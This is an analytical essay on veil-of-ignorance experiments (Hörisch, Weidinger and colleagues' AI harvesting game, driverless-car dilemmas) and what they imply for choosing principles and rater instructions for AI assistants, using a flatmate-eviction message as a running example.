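People who protect the lowest position behind a veil of ignorance may care about whoever ends up there, or they may be insuring themselves against ending up there. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk*, Hörisch (2008) designed an experiment to tell these motives apart. Participants decided how to divide 12 units of money between two roles. The first role started with all 12, and each unit passed to the second lost half its value.

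| Units passed on | First role gets | Second role gets | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Participants should pass on nothing under Harsanyi's rule, applied to the money itself, and 8 under the worst-off principle. The experiment had three versions. In the ordinary version, participants knew they had the first role and another person had the second. In the veil version, they decided before a random draw gave them one role and another person the other. In the risk version, they faced the same draw, but nobody filled the other role and its money was not paid out.

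The veil and risk versions expose participants to the same gamble. If the same person passes on more in the veil version than in the risk version, the extra can't be insurance, and concern for the other player is the likely reason. All 167 participants played the risk version, 131 of them also played the veil version, and the other 36 also played the ordinary version.

Participants passed on significantly more behind the veil than when they knew their role, but only about 14% behaved as the worst-off principle requires. Men passed on about as much in the risk version as behind the veil, which suggests that most of them were insuring themselves. Women passed on more when another person was involved. The same author's published article, Schildberg-Hoerisch (2010), concludes that many people choose more equal divisions for reasons other than insurance.

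The result weakens a standard objection to Rawls, that only someone with an unlimited fear of risk would follow his rule. A person with an ordinary attitude to risk could choose the equal division because they dislike leaving someone else with nothing. The wish to protect oneself is also a less dependable motive in AI rating than in the laboratory, where participants behind the veil could go home with nothing. A rater will never receive the message telling the flatmate to leave.

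### Hiding a role from people who know who they are

Many critics doubt that anyone can choose from behind a veil of ignorance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that people can't set aside their own interests or the outlook formed by their culture, experience and genes. A landlord who works as a rater can pretend not to know which party they are, but will probably still think about rent and notice periods as a landlord does.

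Rawls replied that anyone can reason from behind the veil at any time, without forgetting who they are, by refusing to use arguments that depend on the hidden facts. The landlord would have to drop the argument that tenants who stay on cost landlords money, unless it would also persuade someone who might be the tenant. This works for arguments that people can recognise as self-serving, but it is harder to drop an assumption that doesn't feel like an argument, such as that everyone has parents they can move back in with.

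Another reply is that people don't need to pretend ignorance when they are really uncertain about what they will get. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses the first piece, the one cutting knows who they are and still has a reason to cut evenly. Hörisch's participants knew their own sex and abilities, but not which role they would get or what it would pay.

Money suits this method because nearly everyone wants more of it. A random draw can give a rater four units of money, but it can't put the rater through the flatmate's eviction. A developer could come closer to the method by paying each rater a bonus that depends on how a randomly chosen party judged the response. The rater then wouldn't know whose opinion counted, but the developer would need first-person labels from users, flatmates and landlords.

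A simpler option is to hide information from raters instead of asking them to ignore it. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) accept that nobody can occupy Rawls's imagined position, but point to institutions that achieve part of its purpose. Some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, and scientific journals hide authors' names from reviewers. A developer could similarly rewrite the request in the third person, so that the rater reads about two people sharing a flat and doesn't know which of them asked for help. This would remove the user's advantage of telling the story without requiring the rater to imagine anything.

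Blinding doesn't always work, because other details can reveal what someone has hidden. Hertwig and colleagues note that an algorithm without access to people's race may infer it from their postal codes. Similarly, a rater may guess that the request came from the person who wants the flat to themselves. Hiding a relevant fact can also do harm. Women are less likely to reoffend than men with similar records, so a risk assessment that ignores gender can keep women in jail unnecessarily before trial. If a developer removed every personal detail from the flatmate request, the rater might not learn that the flatmate uses a wheelchair and can't find a suitable flat within a month.

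## Choosing an AI assistant's principle behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls intended the veil of ignorance for choosing the principles that govern a society's basic institutions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, proposed using it to choose the principles that AI systems follow. Gabriel argued that evidence and reasoning alone are unlikely to end people's disagreements about morality. A company that built one moral theory into a powerful system would therefore impose it on everyone who rejects it, even if the theory were true. On this view, developers need a fair way to choose principles more than they need the correct moral theory.

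Gabriel considered two other ways to choose principles. One was to look for principles that most cultures already accept, such as human rights, and the other was to add up individual people's views, as in voting. Google DeepMind (2020) listed the same three ways in a summary on its website.

Gabriel predicted that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggested more tentatively that they might want humans to keep some control. They might also oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose from it, which could lead them to some version of the worst-off principle. The strictest version would require AI to benefit the world's poorest people before anyone could call it aligned. Gabriel expected different principles for different kinds of AI, since a personal assistant and a system that runs a welfare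 office do different jobs.

### Four fields and an AI helper

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction about gains and losses in five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees, each in their own field. Two fields were dense and two were sparse, and a random draw decided who got which. Bigger harvests earned participants bigger bonuses, up to £1.50.

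The participant had to choose a principle for an AI helper that could collect extra trees. Under the worst-off principle, the AI's instruction was to gather trees for whichever players began the round "most disadvantaged". Under the maximising principle, it was to "Collect as many trees as possible", so the AI helped the players with dense fields, where trees were quicker to collect. The table shows the choice with invented harvests.

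| AI helper's principle | Sparsest field | Sparse field | Dense field | Densest field | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No helper | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Worst-off | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Maximising | 4 | 8 | 24 | 28 | 16 | 4 |

A player who knows they have the densest field gets 8 more trees under the maximising principle than under the worst-off principle, while a player with the sparsest field gets 4 fewer. A player who doesn't know which of the four fields they have can expect 16 trees from the maximising principle and 14 from the worst-off principle. Harsanyi's rule would select the maximising principle, and Rawls's would select the worst-off principle.

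The basic study had six steps.

1. Participants read about the game and the two principles, then answered two questions that checked their understanding. The researchers excluded anyone who got one wrong, and across the five studies this left 2,101 people.
2. One group learned which field they had. The veil group did not.
3. Everyone chose a principle for the AI.
4. The veil group learned their fields, and a chart showed what each player had harvested.
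5. Participants answered the question "Why did you choose this principle?"
6. The computer gave each participant a new random field, and they said which principle they would choose for another round. This round was hypothetical.

The other three players were computer programs, though in four of the five studies the researchers told participants that they were people.

### How many people chose the worst-off principle

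The paper reports the effect of the veil as odds ratios. The odds are the share of people who chose the worst-off principle divided by the share who did not, and the odds ratio is the veil group's odds divided by the informed group's. A ratio of 1 means the veil made no difference. The last column of the table converts each ratio to a percentage, assuming that half of the informed group chose the worst-off principle, as would have happened if everyone had picked the principle that helped their own field.

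| Study | What changed | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Veil group's share, if the informed group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 90% |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 72% |
| 3 | Players moved a figure around a field in real time | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 69% |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | 82% |
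| 5 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 196 | No significant effect | |

The second and third studies are the best guide to the size of the effect, because they were much larger and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. The first study's ratio of 9.3 is probably too high, and its interval is so wide that the true ratio could be close to those of the larger studies.

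The percentages are harder to establish. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) includes a chart for general readers. According to its written description, almost 75% of participants chose the worst-off principle behind the veil and almost 25% chose it otherwise, but the second bar is about half as tall as the first, so at least one of these details is wrong. Shares of 75% and 25% give an odds ratio of 9 (3 divided by 1/3), so the chart probably shows the first study. If the 25% is correct, self-interest can't fully explain the informed group's choices, because many people with sparse fields must also have chosen the maximising principle. They may have thought the point of a harvesting game was to collect as many trees as possible.

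Gabriel and McKee also wrote that the preference for the worst-off principle appeared in all five versions of the game. Dolan (2023) repeated this claim in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. The claim overstates the paper's results, since the veil had no statistically significant effect in the fifth study.

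### Keeping the principle in a different field

Rawls had also predicted that people would still endorse their choice once they knew their place in society. The sixth step of the game tested this. Suppose a participant chose the worst-off principle, got the sparsest field and received 4 extra trees. The computer then gives them the densest field, where the same principle would give them 8 fewer trees than the alternative would. Weidinger and colleagues looked at people in this position, and at those who had gained from the maximising principle in a dense field and were then given a sparse one.

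In the first three studies, participants in the veil group were more likely to keep their choice, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3. Study 2 had enough participants to analyze the two principles separately.

| Principle chosen at first | Veil group who kept it | Informed group who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Maximising | 29% | 33% |

Most people who chose the maximising principle behind the veil gave it up when they drew a sparse field, so the veil didn't make people stick to whichever principle they had chosen.

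However, the two groups in this test differed in more than the veil. An informed participant with a sparse field may have chosen the worst-off principle only for the bonus, and would then drop it when it stopped paying. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose 30 people in 100 always favour the worst off and the other 70 look after themselves. Everyone in the informed group with a sparse field then chooses the worst-off principle, and 30% keep it after moving, as in study 2. If the veil changed no one's mind, only the 30 would keep the principle in the veil group too. They would have to be 66% of those who chose it, so only about 45 in 100 could have chosen it. But 65 in 100 of the informed group would have chosen it, the 30 plus the half of the 70 with sparse fields. The veil would then have made the principle less popular, when it actually made it more popular.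 So the veil does seem to have changed how some people approached the choice.

It is unclear how long that change lasts, because participants made the second choice minutes after the first, with no money at stake, and just after explaining their reasons. Switching would contradict a reason like "it was fairer to everyone" but not one like "I had a sparse field", because the participant's field has changed. The test would be more convincing if participants returned after a month and played a second round for real money.

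### Reasons given afterwards

Previous researchers had often explained choices behind the veil as insurance, but Weidinger and colleagues argued that fairness mattered more. Two raters who didn't know each participant's group marked whether each written explanation mentioned fairness, equality or something similar. Explanations from the veil group mentioned these ideas more often in four of the five studies, with odds ratios between 1.7 and 2.4. The exception was the study in which participants knew that the others were bots.

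The researchers checked how well different facts about people in the veil group predicted their choices. They used a measure that is 0% when a fact doesn't help and 100% when it predicts every choice. In the first study, mentioning fairness scored 51.2% and a questionnaire about willingness to take risks scored 6.5%. Political views scored 2.5% when measured from liberal to conservative and 1.0% when measured from left to right. The other studies showed a similar pattern.

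The comparison between fairness and risk is uneven, though, because the risk questionnaire measured a general attitude, while participants mentioned fairness when explaining the same choice it was supposed to predict. People who told an AI to help the most disadvantaged players will probably call this fair, whatever made them choose it, just as people who told it to collect as many trees as possible will probably mention the number of trees. One would therefore expect a strong link between the choice and its explanation even if fairness had played no part.

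The groups also had different reasons available to them. An informed participant could write "because it helped me", but someone behind the veil hadn't known which principle would help them. Without that reason, fairness could play a larger part in their answers, and so could caution. One participant hadn't known which kind of field they would get, so "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." The researchers quote this as an example of concern for fairness, but it could equally come from someone protecting themselves against getting a bad field.

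Caution about money still probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the bonus was at most £1.50. Asking participants for their reasons before they learned their field would have given better evidence, and so would varying the bonus. If people were insuring themselves, they should choose the principle that favors the worst-off more often when the bonus is larger.

The researchers took the weak link with politics as a sign that the veil might help people with different political beliefs agree. That may be true, but a choice about trees doesn't resemble any party's policy. Politics could matter more if the AI were allocating council housing or places at a good school.

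### Bots, labels and a missing third option

The fourth study is evidence against the idea that participants were only being fair to other people. They knew that the other players were bots, which gain nothing from trees, yet the veil still made the worst-off principle more popular. Mentioning fairness also predicted the choice better than attitudes to risk did (29.8% against 8.9%). Some people may apply fairness out of habit to anything that looks like a group of players, and others may have wanted to protect themselves. Hörisch's experiment also suggested both motives.

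Among participants who knew about the bots, those who had chosen behind the veil were not significantly more likely to keep their choice than those who had chosen without it. Self-protection would explain this, since a player who already has a dense field doesn't need protection and has no obligation to the bots. But the study was small, and the group who stood to lose from their earlier choice was even smaller, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

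The fifth study kept the charts of who would get how many trees but replaced the verbal descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B". Weidinger and colleagues concluded that people need a principle in words to reason about it morally. The original wording may instead have favoured one side. "Disadvantaged" suggests that somebody deserves help, while "as many trees as possible" omits that the extra trees go to the players who already have the most. More neutral labels would be "help the players with sparse fields" and "help the players with dense fields". If the veil still had an effect with those labels, the researchers' explanation would be more plausible.

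In the fifth study, the veil group still mentioned fairness more often than the informed group, but the two groups' choices did not clearly differ. This fits poorly with the claim that the veil leads people to the worst-off principle by making them think about fairness. However, the study had only 196 participants, so it can't rule out a moderate effect.

The game offered only two principles, so it also couldn't show how strongly people favour the worst off. Many of the groups Frohlich and Oppenheimer studied preferred to guarantee a minimum income and then maximise the average. In the invented harvests, the AI could spend a quarter of its time in the sparsest field and the rest in the dense ones, for harvests of 6, 8, 22 and 26. The average would be 15.5, nearly as high as under the maximising principle, and nobody would get fewer than 6 trees. A participant who wanted this mixture would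 have had to choose one of the two principles instead. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixtures, along with principles such as giving everyone the same amount of help.

Luck alone decided who got a sparse field. In their survey of earlier studies, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) found that people care a great deal about why some have more than others. They also found that many people reject the principle that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, and concluded that a majority won't necessarily support policies that put the worst off first. If the sparse fields had gone to players who had done badly in an earlier round, fewer people might have wanted the AI to help those players.

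The experiment's veil hid only a participant's field, and only for a few minutes, whereas Gabriel had imagined people who didn't know who they were or what they believed. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a wealthy person behind either veil keeps a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. That experience matters little for counting trees, but it could matter when choosing a principle for an AI that advises people in debt.

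### What the researchers concluded

In a 2023 Nautilus interview, *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, Weidinger and Gabriel acknowledged many of these limits, describing their studies as a proof of concept with a fairly small number of people in one country. They thought that settling AI's principles required democratically legitimate methods rather than experiments like theirs, but they considered giving priority to the worst off "a good starting point".

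Weidinger, McKee and Gabriel told Dolan that they had tested AI in only one setting, where it shared out a resource. They wanted the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in more countries, as earlier researchers had done with the veil in India, Sweden and the United States. As of late 2026, no one seems to have repeated the harvesting game in either way.

Another untested factor their paper mentions, whether one of the parties owns the AI, matters for assistants. In the game, nobody owned the helper. An assistant such as ChatGPT works for a user who asked for its help and may be paying for it. Many people who would tell a shared helper to favour the worst off might think an assistant should favour its user, just as they expect a solicitor to favour a client.

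### How a developer writes its principles

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, gives the user a special position. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models should follow a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then the user's. The flatmate in the earlier examples gives no instructions, so has no place in the chain. Other rules take account of the flatmate's interests, since one of the document's three goals is to prevent serious harm "to users or others". But a blunt message that leaves someone a few days to move out might not count as serious harm.

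OpenAI defends this arrangement on grounds of freedom. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. This concern resembles Gabriel's worry about imposing one moral theory, but OpenAI responds by leaving more of the decisions to users. A person behind the veil might agree, since they will probably be a user at times and may not want an assistant that puts strangers first.

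Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI also collects public comments. All these people know who they are and roughly how a rule would affect them. A developer that wanted to add a veil could ask them to decide how assistants should treat third parties, and then draw lots to determine who spends a week as a user and who spends it only receiving messages that users wrote with AI. This would give them a small stake in the answer, though few would find it as convincing as the risk of losing a home.

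### From one principle to thousands of responses

Participants in the game chose one principle, and the AI then applied it to fields with known yields. A rater, by contrast, often has to work out what a principle requires for each request. Gabriel proposed using the veil to choose principles rather than to decide separate cases. Weidinger and colleagues explain that this helps because people can read, debate and vote on a principle, which they can't do with a dataset of many thousands of choices.

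A developer could therefore have people choose the principles once, behind the veil, and have a model apply them, so that no rater would have to imagine being the flatmate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model applies principles in Constitutional AI, a training method that starts from a written list of them. The model criticises and revises its own responses using the principles, and the developer trains it on the revised versions. It then produces further responses, a model evaluates them against the same principles, and the developer uses these evaluations to train the reward model.

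Once a principle is chosen, it still has to be applied, which can be difficult. "Help the worst off" is clear when a chart shows that one field has 4 trees and another has 20. In the request about the flatmate, a model has to decide who is worst off. It may be the flatmate, who has nowhere to go, or the user, who wants the flatmate to leave because of threats the flatmate has made. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings on particular disputes. OpenAI adds worked examples to the Spec for this reason.

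A developer could use a method from *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) to check how much a principle leaves undecided. The method starts with existing ratings, has a language model propose principles that might explain them, and keeps those that help a model reproduce the raters' choices. It measures success by the share of comparisons in which the model picks the same response as the rater. If a model following "help the worst off" agreed with only 60% of the choices raters made behind a veil, either the raters had a different principle in mind or the model applied theirs to the wrong people.

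Choosing a general principle can also lead to a different answer from choosing case by case. Suppose every dispute had the same scores as the flatmate example, where the blunt message gives the user 10 and the flatmate 2, and the considerate message, with a month's notice, gives them 6 and 5. Someone who is the user in half of these disputes and the flatmate in the other half averages 6 if assistants write blunt messages and 5.5 if they write considerate ones, so this person has a reason to choose the blunt policy. Someone who never uses an assistant is always the flatmate, and gets 2 under the blunt policy and 5 under the considerate one. People choosing a policy behind the veil would need to know how many people never use an assistant, which a rater who sees a single request has no reason to consider.

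Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI system could decide case by case how much effort to spend. They treat the ideal decision as the agreement that the affected people would reach with unlimited time and information. Following a rule is a cheap way to approximate it, while simulating a negotiation between the parties costs more. They mention modelling a choice behind a veil of ignorance as a further option. The system should pick the method with the highest value of

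expected (gain of person 1 × … × gain of person n) − cost of using the method

An extra minute of computing is hardly worthwhile for a request to reschedule a dinner, but it may be for a message that could make somebody homeless. The formula multiplies people's gains, each measured against what that person would have without an agreement. That suits the harvesting game, where the AI can only add trees. But the flatmate may well be worse off under either message than if they stayed in the flat, and multiplying gains doesn't give a sensible ranking when one of them is a loss.

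### Parties, odds and stakes

A developer may still want raters to judge single responses behind a veil. The instruction would then have to provide what the game provided, starting with a list of the people whose position the rater might occupy. In the flatmate example, the blunt message has the higher average when those people are the user, the flatmate and the landlord. But suppose the flatmate has a young daughter, who would score 1 if they had to leave by Sunday and 5 with a month's notice. Including her lowers the blunt message's average to (10 + 2 + 7 + 1) / 4 = 5, below the other message's average of (6 + 5 + 6 + 5) / 4 = 5.5. Neither the rater nor the developer can include her if the user didn't mention her.

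The odds need the same care. The instruction "You are equally likely to be any of the people involved" is less neutral than it seems, because it gives larger groups more weight. Suppose a landlord asks for help with a letter raising the rent for 50 tenants. Under that instruction, the rater has about a 2% chance of being the landlord, and the tenants' interests count in proportion to their number. If the rater is instead equally likely to have either role, the chance is 50%, and the landlord gets as much weight as all the tenants together.

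Finally, the rater needs to know what each person stands to gain or lose. Participants in the game knew that sparse fields yielded fewer trees, and most saw charts of the harvests under each principle. An equivalent instruction might include the facts that the flatmate has £300 in savings, that the cheapest room nearby requires a £600 deposit, and that the user has a new partner who wants to move in this weekend. Somebody would have to find or invent these facts for each request. At five minutes each, the 33,000 requests in InstructGPT's comparison data would have taken 2,750 hours. The person writing the facts would also influence the ratings at least as much as the raters, but would not be behind a veil of ignorance.

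Raters, unlike the players, would also have nothing at stake. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people have different preferences behind a veil than when they decide for a group as an outside planner. A rater told to imagine a veil is arguably closer to the planner, so even if the harvesting game's results hold in other countries, they may not predict what raters would choose.

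## Driverless-car dilemmas judged as passenger, as pedestrian and without knowing which

Raters judge one response at a time, so their task is closer to experiments on driverless cars, which concern single decisions by a machine, than to the harvesting game, where players chose a principle. Researchers have used the driverless-car experiments to test both assigned roles and the veil of ignorance. In the usual dilemma, a car can't brake in time and must either continue and kill several pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.

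### Approving of a car and buying one

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put versions of this dilemma to Americans in six online surveys. In the first, with 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, with 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

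People were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers. In the third survey, 259 people rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy different models. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a relative riding with them. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that killed the car's own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

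The different questions were about the same outcomes. The own-view instruction resembles the question about buying. A developer who instead asked which response was most moral might get quite different preferences from the same raters.

A law could require every car to minimise deaths, but the participants disliked that idea too. In the sixth survey, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for buying a regulated one. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a law could delay safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. If driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the rule another 10, a one-year delay would cancel out a century of the rule's benefits. Companies that sell AI assistants may have a similar problem if people approve of an assistant that is fair to flatmates but subscribe to one that takes their side.

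These were only stated intentions, from a time when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. The researchers warned that public opinion might change.

### Judging from an assigned viewpoint

Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people driving dilemmas in virtual reality. Each participant saw every scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, watched both things the car could do and chose the more acceptable one. This differs slightly from a role-play instruction, because participants gave their own judgment from that position instead of predicting what a passenger or pedestrian would say.

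In one scene, the car could hit two pedestrians or drive over a cliff with two people inside. The odds of choosing the cliff were 5.3 times as high for observers as for passengers, and 3.6 times as high for pedestrians. At those ratios, if 30% of passengers had chosen the cliff, about 69% of observers and 61% of pedestrians would have chosen it.

When the alternative to hitting the pedestrians was hitting a parked van, nearly everyone chose the van, including those judging as passengers. Viewpoint also made no significant difference to choices between two groups of pedestrians. People seem to have favoured their own position mainly when it put them in serious danger and the numbers on each side were equal.

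Being outside the conflict didn't make observers more certain. When the car had to endanger either adults alone or a smaller group that included children, observers who chose to endanger the adults rated their confidence at about 36 out of 100, while pedestrians who made the same choice rated theirs at 56 to 59.

In the second study, 368 people watched short animations online. A car could either continue towards one to four pedestrians or swerve into a freight train, endangering the car's only occupant. When the car drove itself, people with the passenger's, pedestrian's and observer's views all became more willing to have it swerve once two pedestrians were at risk. Viewpoint mattered more when a human was driving. People with the passenger's view became clearly more willing at three pedestrians and those with the observer's view only at four, while about 68% of those with the pedestrian's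 view wanted the driver to swerve for just one.

This suggests that assigning raters a role may change their judgements little when a machine makes the decision and one option would clearly save more people. But in other experiments with the same three viewpoints, participants strongly favoured protecting themselves even when judging driverless cars, so the second study may understate the effect.

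### Showing people both positions

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that people approve of one car but want to buy another because they usually read the dilemma from only one position in the crash. In the one-sided version, participants read that they were the sole passenger. In the fuller version, they read that a buyer was equally likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian. People who read the fuller version were more willing both to approve of the car that saved more lives and to buy it, which removed the gap between their approval and their willingness to buy.

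It is less clear that this would happen when people buy real cars. Buyers are safer in a car that protects its passengers, and when they go for a walk, the cars that might hit them belong to other people. The fuller version gives them a reason to want every car to save the larger number, but little selfish reason to buy one that does. Participants may have treated their purchase as if it set the rule for all cars.

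### An equal chance of being each person

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 people. People in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being each person affected, and said what they would want from a purely selfish point of view. Then they judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, without the veil. In the basic design, the control group judged only the ordinary version.

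Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, explain the wording with the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley would save five others. A participant who is equally likely to be any of the six has a five-in-six chance of living if the decision-maker pushes and a one-in-six chance otherwise. In the hospital case, as Ladders describes it, one patient's oxygen could save nine earthquake victims. The charity case involved a real $200 donation, and Marketplace (2020) gives the odds participants saw.

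| Case | Option that helps more people | Chance of being someone it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Push one person to save five | 5 in 6 |
| Hospital | Take one patient off oxygen to save nine | 9 in 10 |
| Driverless car | Kill the passenger to save nine pedestrians | 9 in 10 |
| Charity | Cure blindness in India instead of the United States | 2 in 3 |

In all four cases, participants who had first done the veil exercise were more likely to choose the option that helped more people. This was true even in the footbridge case, where relatively few people normally favour pushing.

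This procedure measures what people think after the veil is lifted, whereas the harvesting game measured what people chose behind it, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A developer would have to decide which answer to record. Raters could first consider the question behind the veil and then say which response is better, or the developer could train the assistant on the choice raters made when they imagined they might be the flatmate.

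The 2021 paper tested the procedure on a less abstract problem, with 414 people and then another 1,276. A doctor has one ventilator left and two patients, a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Without the veil exercise, older participants tended to oppose giving it to the younger patient. Those who first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient tended to support it. This is good evidence that the exercise can reduce the influence of people's own interests, at least for a few minutes.

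### What the controls rule out

The veil exercise also makes people calculate odds and think about everyone involved, either of which could have changed their answers. Huang and colleagues therefore gave the control group a similar exercise in an experiment on the car dilemma with 735 people. People in the veil group had a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger and a 9-in-10 chance of being one of nine pedestrians. Those in the control group had a 9-in-10 chance of being the passenger. Both groups then judged the ordinary dilemma, and the veil group was more favourable to the car that saved the nine.

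The researchers concluded that impartiality made the difference. But reversing the odds also reverses the selfish answer, since a probable pedestrian wants the car to swerve and a probable passenger wants it to continue. If people tend to repeat their first answer, the two groups will differ even if neither has become more impartial.

Huang and colleagues report that their experiments together rule out such anchoring, along with probabilistic reasoning and general perspective-taking, as explanations for the effect. A sharper test would keep swerving as the selfish choice but remove the impartiality. Participants could have a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger and a 9-in-10 chance of being one particular pedestrian, with no chance of being any of the other eight. They would still want the car to swerve, but for the sake of one person. If this changed later judgments as much as the veil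 did, equal concern for everyone would not be the cause.

*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) also found that the veil affected judgments about driverless cars, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants got the information. Participants who were personally involved in the scenario were less willing to choose the option that saved more lives. Raters might also respond differently if they read the user's complaint before learning that they could be the flatmate. A developer could test this by reversing the order for half the raters.

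### Why this veil favours the larger number

With n pedestrians and one passenger, an equal chance of being each person gives these chances of survival:

P(survive if the car swerves) = n / (n + 1)

P(survive if the car continues) = 1 / (n + 1)

Even a selfish person should want the car to swerve whenever there are at least two pedestrians, because they are more likely to be a pedestrian than the passenger. Martin and colleagues criticised the earlier experiments for these unequal odds and made the two roles equally likely. The table compares the wordings for one passenger and nine pedestrians.

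| What the participant imagines | Chance of surviving if the car swerves | Chance of surviving if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of being each of the ten people | 90% | 10% |
| Equal chance of being on either side | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed odds | 10% | 90% |

In the second row, self-interest gives no reason to prefer either action. Participants who still want the car to swerve must have some other reason, and the number of lives is the obvious one. The results with equal roles therefore suggest that the odds don't fully explain why people prefer to save the larger number. Many people have that preference without any veil. In a survey of members of the public described in *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, an overwhelming majority chose to send a lifeboat to five people rather than to one.

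Some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin to decide whether a rescue boat goes to five people or to one, so that all six have the same chance of rescue. Behind a veil with equal odds of being each person, the coin gives a 50% chance of survival, while sending the boat to the five gives 83%. This makes the coin look like the worse choice, but a philosopher who favours it could object that the exercise assumes only a person's overall chance of survival matters, and that the person on their own is entitled to a chance too.

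The harvesting game also gave participants an equal chance of being each player, yet it made the worst-off principle more popular. The results probably differ because participants were choosing between different options. The next table applies the averaging rule and the worst-off principle to three of the cases, using the invented harvests from earlier.

| Case | Option | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
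| Car | Swerve | 90% survive | Death |
| Car | Continue | 10% survive | Death |
| Ventilator | Younger patient gets it | Die at 72.5 | Die at 65 |
| Ventilator | Older patient gets it | Die at 52.5 | Die at 25 |
| Harvest | Help the worst-off players | 14 trees | 8 trees |
| Harvest | Collect as many trees as possible | 16 trees | 4 trees |

Somebody dies whichever way the car goes, so the worst position is equally bad either way and the choice depends on the average outcome. In the ventilator case, helping the worst-off and maximising the average both favour the younger patient. The two rules conflict only in the harvesting game. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off player in that game can therefore consistently want the car to swerve, and the car experiments can't show whether people would accept a lower average to help whoever has least.

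Choices behind the veil of ignorance also depend on whether people count lives or years of life. Exactly one patient survives in the ventilator case, so counting lives would produce a tie. Participants read in the instructions that the older patient would gain 15 years and the younger one 55, which gave them a reason to prefer the younger patient.

The veil of ignorance can lead to a different result when people choose between other options. Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study in which people's status changed over five rounds. Behind the veil, they preferred inequality that favoured those at the top. Once they knew their places, people at the bottom wanted more equality and people at the top were satisfied. So a developer can't assume that a veil will protect the flatmate just because it helped the players with sparse fields.

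### From fatal crashes to everyday messages

A passenger and a pedestrian both want to live, so participants don't have to work out what either would prefer. The experiments test whether people weigh those interests fairly, but hardly test how accurately they judge someone else's interests. A rater judging the flatmate messages has to work out what other people's interests are as well as weigh them fairly.

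The outcomes in these dilemmas are also certain. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged this and gave a harder example, in which a car could avoid a motorcyclist by hitting a wall, and its passenger would be more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, studied more ordinary choices by asking nearly 11,000 people in eight countries where in its lane a driverless car should travel. Moving away from a cyclist reduces the risk to the cyclist and may increase another risk, but no one is certain to die. Preferences were similar across countries, but people did not simply try to minimise harm, although they often do in crash dilemmas.

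Kallioinen and colleagues, following a later argument by Bonnefon's team, defend the dilemmas as a way to study conflicts that appear across many journeys. Driverless cars might reduce total deaths while shifting some of the remaining danger from passengers to pedestrians. Assistants could have a similar effect if they made millions of messages slightly better for the sender and slightly worse for the recipient. The pattern could be unfair even if no single message did obvious harm. Kallioinen and colleagues still warn against basing laws or ethical rules on responses to simplified dilemmas.

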